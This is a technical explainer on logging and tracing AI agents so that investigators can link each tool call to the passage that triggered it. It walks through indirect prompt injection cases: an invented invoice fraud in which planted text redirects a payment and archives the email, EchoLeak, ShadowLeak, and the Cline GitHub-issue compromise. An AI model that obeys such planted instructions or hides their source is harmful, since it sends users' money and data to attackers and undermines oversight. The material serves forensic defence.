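# Span attribution for AI agents: tracing each tool call to the retrieved text that triggered it

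## How an agent comes to act on text it has read

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, chooses a tool, reads what the tool returns, and repeats this until it has finished the task. The tools are software functions, which may search a mailbox, open a file or send a payment. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and any of it can affect what the agent does next. Span attribution traces an agent's action back to the stretches of text that led to it. This matters most after something has gone wrong. For example, if an agent sent money to the wrong account, an investigator has to find out which email, document or stored note the account details came from.

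### The agent loop

Codex, OpenAI's software agent, is a well-documented example. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a loop that starts when the user types a request. The program around the model then assembles the model's input, a list of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the working environment and, last, the user's message. Each item in the list has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Many agents add a retrieval step here, in which the program looks up documents or saved notes that seem relevant and puts them in the list.

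The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. A call to `send_money`, for instance, might give a recipient, an amount and a date. The program, not the model, runs the tool. It then appends the call and its output to the list and queries the model again with the longer list. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

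Codex sends the whole list with every model call, so the input to one call is normally an exact prefix of the input to the next. An email that entered at the first step is normally still there at the tenth. Before the list outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the list with a shorter one, part of which is an encrypted item. The text the model received therefore depends on which call is being traced.

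He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, which presents a defence against attacks on agents, put the same loop into mathematics:

$$H_t = (T_u,\; A_{1:t-1},\; O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ the agent's earlier actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ everything the tools have returned. Together they make up $H_t$, the context at step $t$. The model, $\pi$, samples its next action $A_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on all of $H_t$, so the same context can yield a different action on another occasion. The action carries no label showing which part of the context mattered, so every passage (any stretch of text in the model's input, such as an email, a chunk of a document or a tool result) is at first a candidate.

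### Two meanings of "span"

Software engineers have long recorded step-by-step work like this. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines a span in its *Traces* documentation as a unit of work with a name, start and end times, and any details the developer attaches. Spans from the same request share an identifier and together form a trace. Each span except the first also holds the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. For an agent, a trace records one run, and each span within it records one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

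In research on language models, "span" often means a piece of text. *TRACER* (2026), a method for deciding how much of each tool's output an agent should keep in its context, uses "span" for text that the agent has dropped, and proposes matching later tool calls to the dropped spans they resemble. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word both for OpenTelemetry's timed operations and for the finest level of detail at which anyone can trace text. The "span" in "span attribution" is text. An investigator who wants the email behind a payment, and asks an engineer for "the span behind the payment", may well receive the timing record of the payment call instead. It is safer to say *trace span* for the timed operation and *passage* for the text.

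### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can exploit the loop without access to the agent, by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read as data, such as a web page or an email. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the system treats the text as an order. A database can keep commands apart from stored data, but a language model just predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and David C thinks this weakness may never be completely fixed. An injection can also read like ordinary text. He and colleagues show a message, written in the tone of office policy, that describes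 a "post-onboarding protocol" of sending all of a company's Slack messages to an outside address. It contains no phrase like "ignore previous instructions", and it got past one published detector.

It is harder to say how common such attacks are. OWASP (2026), a non-profit security foundation, says its latest list of risks to language-model applications is based on thousands of real-world AI security incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection tops that list for the third year in a row, though relatively few incidents of it have been recorded. The ranking seems to reflect practitioners' judgement of the danger more than a count of losses.

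### The Northfield payment

In this invented incident, a company uses an accounts assistant, an agent with access to the company's mail, files, calendar and bank account. The user asks the assistant to pay the Northfield invoice, and the model reads six passages during the run.

| Passage | What it is | What it contains | How it reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The Northfield invoice | Account A | Result of T2 |
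| P2 | Record of an old payment to Northfield | Account A | Retrieved at the start |
| P3 | A newsletter | Nothing about the payment | Result of T1 |
| P4 | An email about the invoice | Account B, and a request to archive the thread after payment | Result of T1 |
| P5 | A calendar entry | Nothing about the account | Retrieved at the start |
| P6 | A note in the agent's memory | Account B | Retrieved at the start |

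The model makes four tool calls. T1, `search_mail`, looks for messages about Northfield and returns P3 and P4. T2, `read_file`, opens the invoice, P1. T3, `send_money`, pays the invoice to account B, which does not belong to Northfield. T4, `archive_thread`, removes thread 17, the mail conversation containing P4, from the inbox. The assistant then reports that it has paid the invoice.

A trace of this run would hold ten trace spans, one for the whole run, four for the tool calls, and five for the model calls. The last model call produced the closing message. All six passages were in the input by the time the model produced T3. At T4 the input also held the bank's confirmation of the payment. None of the four tool calls writes to the agent's memory, so P6 must date from an earlier run.

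In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined similar payments in saved runs of agents in AgentDojo Banking, a test environment with a simulated bank. In one run, the agent opened a bill with `read_file` and in its next action used `send_money` to pay the account number on the bill. They write that after such a transfer, an investigator may need to establish what the agent submitted, where the destination account had appeared beforehand, and which record the agent cited. Only one earlier record contained the account in their example, compared with two in the Northfield case, P4 and P6.

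Once the company learns where its money went, the usual phases of incident response apply. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers each of them. Responders detect the incident and confirm that it is real. They keep it from spreading; here they might switch off `send_money` and ask the bank to stop the transfer. They look for the cause by reconstructing the sequence of events and the weaknesses behind it. They remove the cause, including any way back in for the attacker, then restore normal service and confirm that it works. The phases overlap, and according to the guidance, a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal. If the responders in their hurry delete the email, P4, but overlook the note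 in memory, P6, the next Northfield invoice may go to account B as well.

### Explicit flow and implicit influence

T3 and T4 leave different evidence for an investigator. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference with two terms from software security. A source is a tool whose output may carry an attacker's text, such as `search_mail` here. A sink is a tool whose use can do harm, such as `send_money`. `archive_thread` is also a sink, though a less obvious one, because it moved the suspicious email out of sight.

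In an explicit flow, content from a passage reappears in the arguments of a tool call, copied or reworded. Cai and colleagues describe a research agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's language and include it in its memo. The memo then describes the patient's cancer and treatment without quoting the note, so a search for identical wording would miss the connection. T3 is a simpler instance because the recipient in the call, account B, appears character for character in P4 and P6.

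Implicit influence occurs when a passage changes which tool the agent calls, or whether it calls one at all, but none of the passage's content appears in the arguments. Cai and colleagues define it by a counterfactual, which is that the agent would act differently if the passage were replaced with neutral text. (Investigators can approximate this by replaying a recorded model call with the passage removed.) Cai and colleagues give the example of a poisoned search result containing an instruction to submit findings to an outside address before running any code, which the agent follows. This example is not purely implicit, because the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the call. Real attacks will often combine implicit influence with copied content.

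T4 is a cleaner case. The user never mentioned archiving anything. P4 did, but it said only that the thread should go to the archive after payment. The number 17 is the mail system's label for the conversation, so T4's arguments contain nothing from the email's text and would be the same if the user had asked for the archiving. Cai and colleagues count text that returns from an agent's memory, like P6, as another class. That text still has to influence the call in one of these two ways, and their method reports it only when it does.

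He and colleagues make a related distinction between attackers who need the agent to use an extra tool and attackers who only alter the arguments of a tool the task already requires. T4 is an example of the first kind and T3 of the second. They consider altered arguments harder to defend against in general, because a defender can't remove `send_money` from an agent whose job is to pay invoices. But altered arguments tend to be easier to investigate, because the altered argument leaves an account number to search for, while the extra call may leave nothing.

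Even the account number occurs in two passages, so searching for it cannot show whether the model drew on the email, the note or both. The call itself also cannot show whether anything improper took place. *AgentSentry* (2026), another defence against injection, starts from the observation that the same action may be a legitimate continuation of the user's request or the product of outside text. For example, suppliers do change banks, and people do archive threads they have dealt with. A user who says "pay the invoice" presumably lets the invoice determine the account, but has not authorised an email to do so. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish what influenced an action from what justifies it, because a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it.

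A harmful action is not proof of an attack either. The campaign behind Yun and colleagues' study completed 694 runs, of which 23 were classed as incidents under fixed rules about what the user had authorised. Five of the 23 came from groups of runs in which no attack text had reached the agent. Another 277 runs stayed unresolved under the same rules. The records linked the first unauthorised action to an earlier input that qualified as its source in only three of the 23 incidents, even though this was a simulated bank whose operators had set out to keep good records. The company that paid account B also has to work out which passages led to T3 and T4, and how sure anyone can be, from whatever it happened to save.

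## Why a log of commands does not show the cause

Suppose the company had saved only the commands that its assistant carried out. The log of the Northfield run would have four lines.

| Call | Tool | Arguments | Permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | `search_mail` | query: Northfield | Yes | Success |
| T2 | `read_file` | file: the Northfield invoice | Yes | Success |
| T3 | `send_money` | recipient: account B; amount: the invoice total | Yes | Success |
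| T4 | `archive_thread` | thread: 17 | Yes | Success |

Nothing here looks wrong, and several explanations would have produced exactly the same log:

- The user asked for account B by typing it into the request.
- The model made a mistake, such as picking up the account number of a different supplier.
- Northfield really did change banks, and account B is its new account.
- An outsider planted account B in something that the assistant read.

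The company should respond differently to each cause. If the user typed in account B, managers need to talk to the user, and the security team needs to check whether someone else was using the user's login. If the model made a mistake, the company should try to get the money back and start checking recipients before paying them, but there is no attacker to look for. If the supplier really changed banks, the company only needs to confirm the change and update the supplier's record. Planted text takes the most work, because the company has to find every copy, including any in the agent's memory, and check whether other employees' assistants have read it.

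The company can call Northfield to find out whether it has changed banks, and a saved copy of the user's request would show whether the user typed account B. The bank might find out who owns the account. But none of this would show how the number reached the assistant, which the company needs to know to prevent a second payment.

Fraudsters have already tried something close to the Northfield attack. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried fake invoices for about $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers. They also contained instructions for email agents in text hidden from human readers. An investigator who later opens such an email in an ordinary mail program may therefore miss the words that the agent acted on. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web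 Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found similar hidden text on websites, meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

### Attacks made of permitted steps

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how an attacker could have used it to steal a company's data with one email. The email looks like a normal business request to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot about a confidential matter, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files. Copilot then follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically loads the image through a Microsoft Teams service that the security settings allow, which sends the details to the attacker's server.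 The email also contains an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer does not show where the image came from.

Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the researchers published their work in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft still rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

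An investigator of an attack like this would probably begin with Copilot's audit records. According to Microsoft's documentation, these list the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, what it did with each, whether it succeeded, and whether Microsoft detected an injection in any of them. Microsoft (2026) describes such data as "metadata-first", meaning it covers who used the AI system, when, and which resources were involved. According to the company's guide for investigators, quoted by TechInformed, "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text". Microsoft says a separate tool lets investigators view the full interaction.

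Many command logs lack a list of resources like this one, which would include the attacker's email. But the list would also include every file that Copilot had good reason to read, and the email would presumably not be flagged, since EchoLeak's wording got past Microsoft's detector. The full prompt and response would not identify the cause either. The prompt was an innocent question, and the response would contain the odd image address but nothing to show who wanted it there. The investigator would have to open the listed items one by one, and would find the email only if nobody had deleted it.

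In some cases even the harmful request is missing from the company's logs. ShadowLeak, a similar attack, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the visit might leave no record in the user's browser or on the company's machines, because the agent ran on the provider's servers.

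EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by researchers, but the compromise of Cline in early 2026 was a real intrusion. Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort new issues (bug reports and requests) posted on its GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could open an issue, and that the agent could run commands while analysing it. An attacker could use the agent to reach the system that published Cline's software and steal its credentials. On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. It installed an extra program, itself harmless, on users' machines.

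Cline then compared its releases with its source code and publishing records, and checked every change to the main branch. These checks covered only what its systems had produced. Cline writes that an attacker "could craft an issue title" with instructions for the agent, but it does not identify a particular issue. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026), the researcher who had reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, describes failed publishing runs that showed signs of an intrusion. Khan also could not tell from these runs whether the intruder had come in through the agent.

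Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found the likely entry point. On 28 January someone opened a GitHub issue and used its title to instruct the agent to install a package before continuing its work. About five minutes later the same account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The issue has since been deleted, but Bargury recovered the original title from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. Installing a package was within the agent's permissions, so the command alone would not have revealed the attack. No public archive keeps copies of a company's private email, so the Northfield investigators could not count on having a similar record.

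### Tracing an intrusion backwards

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins faced a similar problem long before there were AI agents. BackTracker, a tool that researchers at the University of Michigan presented in 2003, logs operating-system events in which one object can affect another, such as a process (a running program) reading or writing a file. The investigator supplies a starting point, such as a suspicious file, and the tool reads the log from the end towards the beginning. If an event at time $t$ let object $a$ affect object $b$, the tool adds $a$ to its graph $G$ when

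$$b \in G \quad \text{and} \quad t < \tau(b), \qquad \text{and sets} \quad \tau(a) = t.$$

Here $\tau(b)$ is the time after which changes to $b$ no longer matter to the investigation. For instance, if a process wrote the suspicious file at 10:00, a document that it first read at 10:05 stays out of the graph. In an attack on a test server, this method traced a suspicious program back to the archive that had contained it, then to the download of that archive, and then to the web server where the attacker had got in.

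The method works less well for programs that run for a long time and read a lot. If a browser has loaded ten pages and then saves a file, the graph connects the file to all ten. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) calls this problem dependence explosion, because each output may depend on every earlier input. The paper's solution is to divide a running program into smaller units and trace those. *MPI* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2017) also does this, and treats events in different units as independent unless something specific links them. In a browser, a unit might be one tab.

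Dividing an agent's run by model call, the obvious unit, hardly helps to find the cause of a tool call, because the model reads its whole input at every step. Suppose an investigator draws an edge from each passage to each tool call that the model made after reading it. T1 gets three edges, because P2, P5 and P6 were in the input from the start. T2 gets five, and T3 and T4 get six each, not counting the bank's confirmation, for a total of 20 edges. The harmless calendar entry, P5, has four of them, one more than P4, the email with the fraudulent account number. If a longer run adds one passage before each call and never drops any, $n$ calls produce $n(n+1)/2$ edges, or 5,050 for 100 calls.

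The edges accurately record what the model received. In the terms of Wang and colleagues' survey, "use" over-approximates dependence, so a record of everything a step used will include the passages it depended on, along with many that made no difference. The survey leaves chronological order out of its list of relations because one event preceding another does not establish a dependency.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a different system from the AgentSentry defence, draws far fewer edges. It records which earlier tool call, or which part of the user's request, supplied each argument, and connects only those. T3 would get an edge from T1 for the recipient, because T1's results contained account B, but no edge from the calendar entry. T4 would presumably also get an edge from T1, since the search results would have supplied the thread number. But that edge would show only where the number came from,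 not why the agent decided to archive.

### From presence to justification

"The email caused the payment" can mean several things, and an investigator should know which the evidence supports. The table lists five claims from weak to strong, with an example of how each might apply to the Northfield payment.

| Claim | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage was present | P4 was in the input when the model produced T3 | A record of the input |
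| Its content reappears in the call | Account B is in both P4 and T3 | A comparison of the two texts |
| The agent cited it | The assistant names P4 as the source of the account number | The agent's own words |
| It influenced the call | Without P4, the model would have been less likely to pay account B | Replays with and without P4 |
| It justified the call | P4 was a good enough reason to pay account B | A check of P4 against the user's request and the sender's authority |

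Wang and colleagues distinguish what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what supports it. Each requires different evidence. The program around the model can record what happened, so a log can establish whether a passage was present. Investigators have to infer influence, for example from replays, because no log records what the model would have done without a passage. They judge support by comparing the content of the evidence with the action, whether or not the agent read that evidence. A letter from Northfield in a filing cabinet could justify paying account B even if the assistant had never seen it.

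The claims do not always build on one another. P4 may well have influenced T4, though none of its text reappears in that call. The invoice, P1, justified a payment to account A that the assistant never made. The agent's citation ranks above matching content in the table because it is at least a statement about why the agent acted, but Wang and colleagues consider self-reports the weakest kind of link. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a note it never mentions. An attacker can also tell the model not to mention the attacker's text, as the EchoLeak email did.

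For the Cline intrusion, the archive shows the issue's title and when it appeared. Khan had tested similar titles on a copy of Cline's project, and the model followed the instructions in them in every attempt. The real title very likely worked too, although a test on a copy cannot prove what happened in the original run.

Three of the explanations for the Northfield payment now look different. If an outsider planted the account number, P4 or P6 influenced T3 and nothing justified it. If Northfield changed banks, a passage may have influenced T3 in the same way, but the call was justified. If the model mixed up two suppliers, account B may appear in the input only as someone else's account, or not at all.

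### When a command log is enough

A security team could reasonably argue that a full command log and the user's request are enough for most incidents. Comparing T3 with the request shows that the assistant paid an account the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to call the bank and switch off `send_money`. Cline removed its vulnerable agents within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure, without needing to know which issue the intruder had used. The unauthorised release came later because Cline had revoked the wrong credential, a mistake that knowing the issue's title would not have prevented.

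Conventional attacks are often fairly simple as well. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 596 alerts from the security centre of a large internet company. Most of the attack chains had between three and ten steps, and most attacks were over within four hours. About 40% of the alerts kept recurring, which the researchers take as a strong sign that earlier investigations had missed the way in. The share is probably lower for incidents in general, because they concentrated on cases that the company's older system had handled badly, and the study doesn't measure how often agents are attacked twice. Missing the way in can leave a company open to another attack. Li and colleagues give the example of Toll Group, which failed to find the initial point of compromise after a ransomware attack in early 2020. Attackers struck again in May and took 200 GB of data.

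A command log may be enough for an agent that reads only its company's price list. But the accounts assistant reads outsiders' mail and can send money, and some of what it read never went through a tool call. The program retrieved P6, the note with account B, before the model made its first call, so even a complete log of commands would have no entry for it.

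## Recording what the model read before each call

To catch a note like P6, recording has to begin before the first tool call, when the program around the model assembles the input. That program fetches the saved notes, receives the tool results and sends the finished input to the model, so it is best placed to record all three. An investigator should later be able to pick any tool call, find the model call that produced it, and rebuild the text the model received.

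Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that its own agents' application logs were not enough to show what the model read before each call. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes how the company began recording the whole path from a request to an action.

### Instrumenting the agent

The program needs five additions:

1. When a passage enters the run, save its text with an identifier and a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and changing a single character produces a different one.
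2. Save where the passage came from, who wrote it, when the program fetched it, and how far the company trusts the author.
3. Just before each model call, save an input list, which gives the identifiers of everything the model is about to receive, in order.
4. When the model responds with a tool call, save the call together with the identifier of the model call that produced it.
5. Whenever the program shortens, summarises, reorders or drops text, save what it did.

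A passage needs both an identifier and a hash. If P4 reached the assistant twice, once through a search and once when the assistant opened the thread, the two copies would have the same hash but different identifiers. An investigator could then see that the same text arrived by two routes. The hash should cover the text the model receives, including any words a mail program would hide from a person. A second hash, of the original email, lets the investigator confirm that the message still on the mail server is the one the assistant read.

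The size of a passage matters too. T1 returned the newsletter and the email about the invoice in one result. If the program saves that result as a single passage, the investigator can't easily test the email's effect separately from the newsletter's. It is better to split results where the source divides them, such as between emails or files.

Origin and author need separate fields, because P3 and P4 both came from the company's own mailbox although outsiders wrote them. An email's sender address can be false, so the program should also save whether the mail server verified it. Fixed rules should set the trust level before the model reads the passage. If the model set it, an attacker could write text that causes the model to assign a higher level. The agent wrote the note in P6 but may have copied the account number from an outsider's email, so the program should label P6 "unknown" until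 someone traces the run that wrote it.

The input list has to include the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the agent's earlier tool calls as well as the six passages. Otherwise the investigator could not rule out that the user had typed account B. Suppose $L_k$ is the input list for model call $k$, with $m$ items, and $x_i$ is the saved text with identifier $i$. The investigator can rebuild the input as

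$$X_k = f\big(x_{L_k(1)},\; x_{L_k(2)},\; \dots,\; x_{L_k(m)}\big)$$

where $f$ is the code that labels the pieces and joins them together. If the program also saved a hash of the request it sent, the investigator can compare it with the hash of $X_k$. A match shows that the record for that call is complete. A mismatch means that some text entered without a record, or that someone has since changed the saved text or the code, which is a good reason to save the program's version number as well.

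For the fourth step, the program only has to save which response contained each tool call, information it already has. Inferring this later from timestamps is unreliable because a model can request several calls at once and some agents run several model calls in parallel. For short labels in the arguments, the program should also save a binding, a stored link from the label to the exact record it named at the time. Without one, the number in T4's arguments may not identify any record if somebody later deletes thread 17.

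The fifth step is to record what happens to text after it arrives. If the program cuts a long file, it should save which characters it kept. It should record a summary as a new passage with its own identifier and a list of the passages it came from. Some changes cannot be recorded fully. For example, the company can save the encrypted item in a compacted Codex conversation but cannot read it, so the last input list before the compaction is the best evidence of what went into it. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers, so the program sends only the newest message. The program then has to build its input list from what it sent earlier, and cannot be certain that the provider used all of it.

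### A complete record for T3

The Northfield run had five model calls, M1 to M5, and the third produced the payment. Its record might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "tool_call": {
    "id": "T3",
    "provider_call_id": "call_7Qd2",
    "issued_by": "M3",
    "tool": "send_money",
    "arguments": {
      "recipient": "account B",
      "amount": "invoice total"
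    },
    "started": "2026-11-16T10:02:24Z",
    "permitted": true,
    "status": "success",
    "result": "R3"
  },
  "model_call": {
    "id": "M3",
    "run": "run-0412",
    "model": "exact model name and version",
    "temperature": 0.2,
    "program_version": "3.8.1",
    "sent": "2026-11-16T10:02:18Z",
    "input_list": ["I1", "D1", "P2", "P5", "P6", "U1",
                   "T1", "P3", "P4", "T2", "P1"],
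    "changes": ["P3: kept characters 1 to 4000 of 9200"],
    "request_hash": "sha256:5be0..."
  },
  "identities": {
    "user": "accounts clerk",
    "agent": "accounts-assistant",
    "credential": "bank-service-07"
  }
}
```

R3 is the bank's confirmation, which became part of the input to M4. T1 and T2 have records of their own, like this one. The other identifiers in the input list lead to entries in the passage store:

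| Item | Origin | Author | Entered | Trust | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | Standing instructions | The company | 10:02:02 | Internal | 0c7d... |
| D1 | Tool descriptions | The company | 10:02:02 | Internal | e19a... |
| U1 | The user's request | The user | 10:02:03 | User | 72f4... |
| P1 | File store, through T2 | Northfield | 10:02:17 | External | a83b... |
| P2 | Payment records | Accounts staff | 10:02:04 | Internal | 4d06... |
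| P3 | Mailbox, through T1 | A newsletter publisher | 10:02:11 | External | 91ce... |
| P4 | Mailbox, through T1 | Sender not verified | 10:02:11 | External | f25d... |
| P5 | Calendar | An employee | 10:02:04 | Internal | 3b78... |
| P6 | The agent's memory | The agent, in an earlier run | 10:02:04 | Unknown | c640... |

The investigator can open U1 in this record and confirm that the user never typed an account number. The record also shows that neither of the two passages with account B, P4 and P6, has a trusted author. It contains everything needed to test later which of the two the model relied on.

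The identities are separate because an agent often works with someone else's credentials. Levine and colleagues note that a service may log an engineer's access token without showing whether the engineer or an agent made the request. They also recommend recording the exact model version, since versions can respond differently to the same prompt. More than 70% of organisations now use three or more models, so the agent's name alone may not identify the model.

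### The OpenTelemetry attributes

A company can take many of its field names from OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the attributes, or details, attached to a trace span. The April 2026 text of *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrieval and the running of tools. A `retrieval` span describes a request to a vector database or search system, and an `execute_tool` span describes one run of a tool. Each attribute has a requirement level, and the software leaves out "opt-in" attributes unless somebody switches them on.

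| Attribute | Trace span | Level | Content in the Northfield run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | All | Required | `retrieval`, `chat` or `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Retrieval | Required when applicable | The store that the program searched |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | Retrieval | Opt-in | The search that found P2, P5 and P6 |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Retrieval | Opt-in | Identifiers and relevance scores of P2, P5 and P6 |
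| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Model call | Opt-in | The messages the model received, in order |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Model call | Opt-in | The model's response, including its request for T3 |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Tool | Recommended | `send_money` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Tool | Recommended if available | The provider's identifier for T3 |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Tool | Opt-in | Account B and the amount |
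| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Tool | Opt-in | The bank's confirmation |

Under the convention, the record of a retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a score, but need not include the document's text, author or hash. The identifier helps only if the store still holds the same version of the document when the investigator looks it up. P1, P3 and P4 would normally not appear under `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`, because they reached the model as tool results. An investigator who checks only the retrieval span would therefore miss the fraudulent email.

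`gen_ai.tool.call.id` comes closest to step four of the procedure. The same identifier appears in the model's request for the tool, on the `execute_tool` span, and in the message that returns the result to the model. The request and the result message are recorded only in opt-in attributes, so with those off, the identifier appears only on the tool span and matches nothing on M3's span. Parent identifiers don't link M3 to T3 either if both are children of the span for the whole run, as they are in the ten-span Northfield trace.

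OpenTelemetry recommends that software not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. On the default settings, a trace of the Northfield run would show that `send_money` ran but not who received the money, which is less than the four-line command log contained.

The convention describes two ways to turn on content recording. The first puts the content directly on the trace spans, which suits testing environments and systems where volume is low and the storage meets privacy rules. The second saves the content in separate storage and puts references to it on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends the second for production systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data. It fits a passage store well, but the document still lists a common format for the references as future work.

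`gen_ai.input.messages` must list messages in the order the program sent them, which makes it a usable input list. But the recording software may let users filter or truncate the messages, and it can cut individual messages while keeping the surrounding structure intact. A recorded email could then look complete even though it is missing its last paragraph, where an attacker may have put the instructions.

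### Status after the 2026 move

These conventions are still changing. According to a summary by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added the MCP conventions, 1.40 added the retrieval span, and 1.41 required the name of an `execute_tool` span to include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry (2026) then created a separate repository for generative AI on 5 May 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions moved there in June and still had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Datadog's monthly summary, *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), reports the move in its June edition and mentions no release of the new repository through October.

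OpenTelemetry (2026) released a beta Python helper library on 23 October, which is the newest evidence of how the conventions work in practice. The library leaves content capture off by default, and its record for a retrieved document has only two fields, identifier and score, both optional. When one search calls another, the library suppresses the inner span to avoid duplicates and copies its details to the outer span, keeping the outer span's values where the two conflict. If the two searches use different stores, the record may therefore name only one of them.

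None of this links a tool call to a passage. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the full list of attributes from before the move, has no attribute for this link, and neither does the October library. The new repository could add one before its first release. For now, a company has to define its own attributes for the input list, the passage hashes and the model call behind each tool call, and keep them alongside the standard ones.

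Old names will also stay in use for some time, because OpenTelemetry specified that software written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep writing them by default. Two agents in one company may therefore record the same detail under different names, such as `gen_ai.system` and its replacement, `gen_ai.provider.name`. An investigator searching several months of traces may need to look for both. Wang recommends that a company keep to one version and test what its software writes.

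### OpenInference and span links

OpenInference is a separate set of conventions from Arize AI, which makes software for monitoring AI systems. It also records retrievals, model calls and tool calls, but its entry for a retrieved document has fields for the text and free-form metadata as well as the identifier and score. A developer could put P4's hash, author and trust level in that metadata without inventing a new attribute. OpenInference also captures inputs and outputs by default, which is better for an investigator but creates more private data to protect.

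A company can use both OpenTelemetry and OpenInference. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes an option that writes OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai` attributes alongside OpenInference's. It also describes a test program that runs the software against simulated model providers and lists any missing standard attributes. But OpenInference's document fields describe what a search returned, so they do not connect a document to a later payment either.

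OpenTelemetry's span links can't fill this gap on their own, because they lead to timed operations and not to pieces of text. A link connects one trace span to another, even one in a different trace, without making either the parent. A developer could link the span that retrieved P6 to the earlier run that wrote the note. But a link from T3 to T1 would lead to a search that returned both the newsletter and the email, without showing which one triggered T3. The developer could add P4's identifier to the link as an attribute, but somebody would first have to determine that P4 triggered T3. While the agent is running, the program can record only that P4 was in the input.

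### Traces that cross the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a client inside the agent's program sends requests to a server that offers tools. The bank might run such a server for `send_money`. Langfuse is another monitoring product, and its documentation, *MCP Tracing*, explains that the client and server produce separate traces by default. The company would have a record of T3 and the bank would have a record of a transfer, but no shared identifier would link the two.

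To join them, the client sends its trace context with the tool call, in a field named `_meta`. The main part is a value called `traceparent`, and the example in the Model Context Protocol proposal for this practice is

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 identify the trace, and the next 16 identify the client's trace span, which becomes the parent of the server's. The final 01 means the client is keeping this trace. Two more keys, `tracestate` and `baggage`, can carry extra details. OpenObserve, another monitoring company, points out that `_meta` travels in the message itself instead of in web headers, so it also works when the server runs on the same machine without a web request.

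The Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the convention among the minor changes in its specification of 28 July 2026. Several tools had already adopted it, and Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, lists OpenInference's Python and TypeScript software among them. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds the context to each outgoing tool call. To read the context on the server, it has to alter the internals of version 1 of the official Python package, but version 2 passes the context on by itself. If a company uses a mixture of versions, some of its traces may stop at the client.

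A joined trace shows that the bank's transfer came from T3, but it contains no information about P4. The closest OpenTelemetry MCP attribute is `mcp.resource.uri`, the address of a file or database table that a server supplied, which can identify where a passage came from. The company could put passage identifiers in `baggage`, but it would then send details of its internal documents to whoever runs the server. It is safer for the company to keep the input list on its own systems and share only the trace identifier. An outside server can also ignore the context or return false records, so the company should rely first on its own copy of the call and its result.

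### Where to capture

Companies can also record outside the program around the model. Some do so at a model gateway, a service that passes requests from many agents to model providers. Others use an MCP proxy, which sits between agents and MCP servers, or monitoring in the operating system.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
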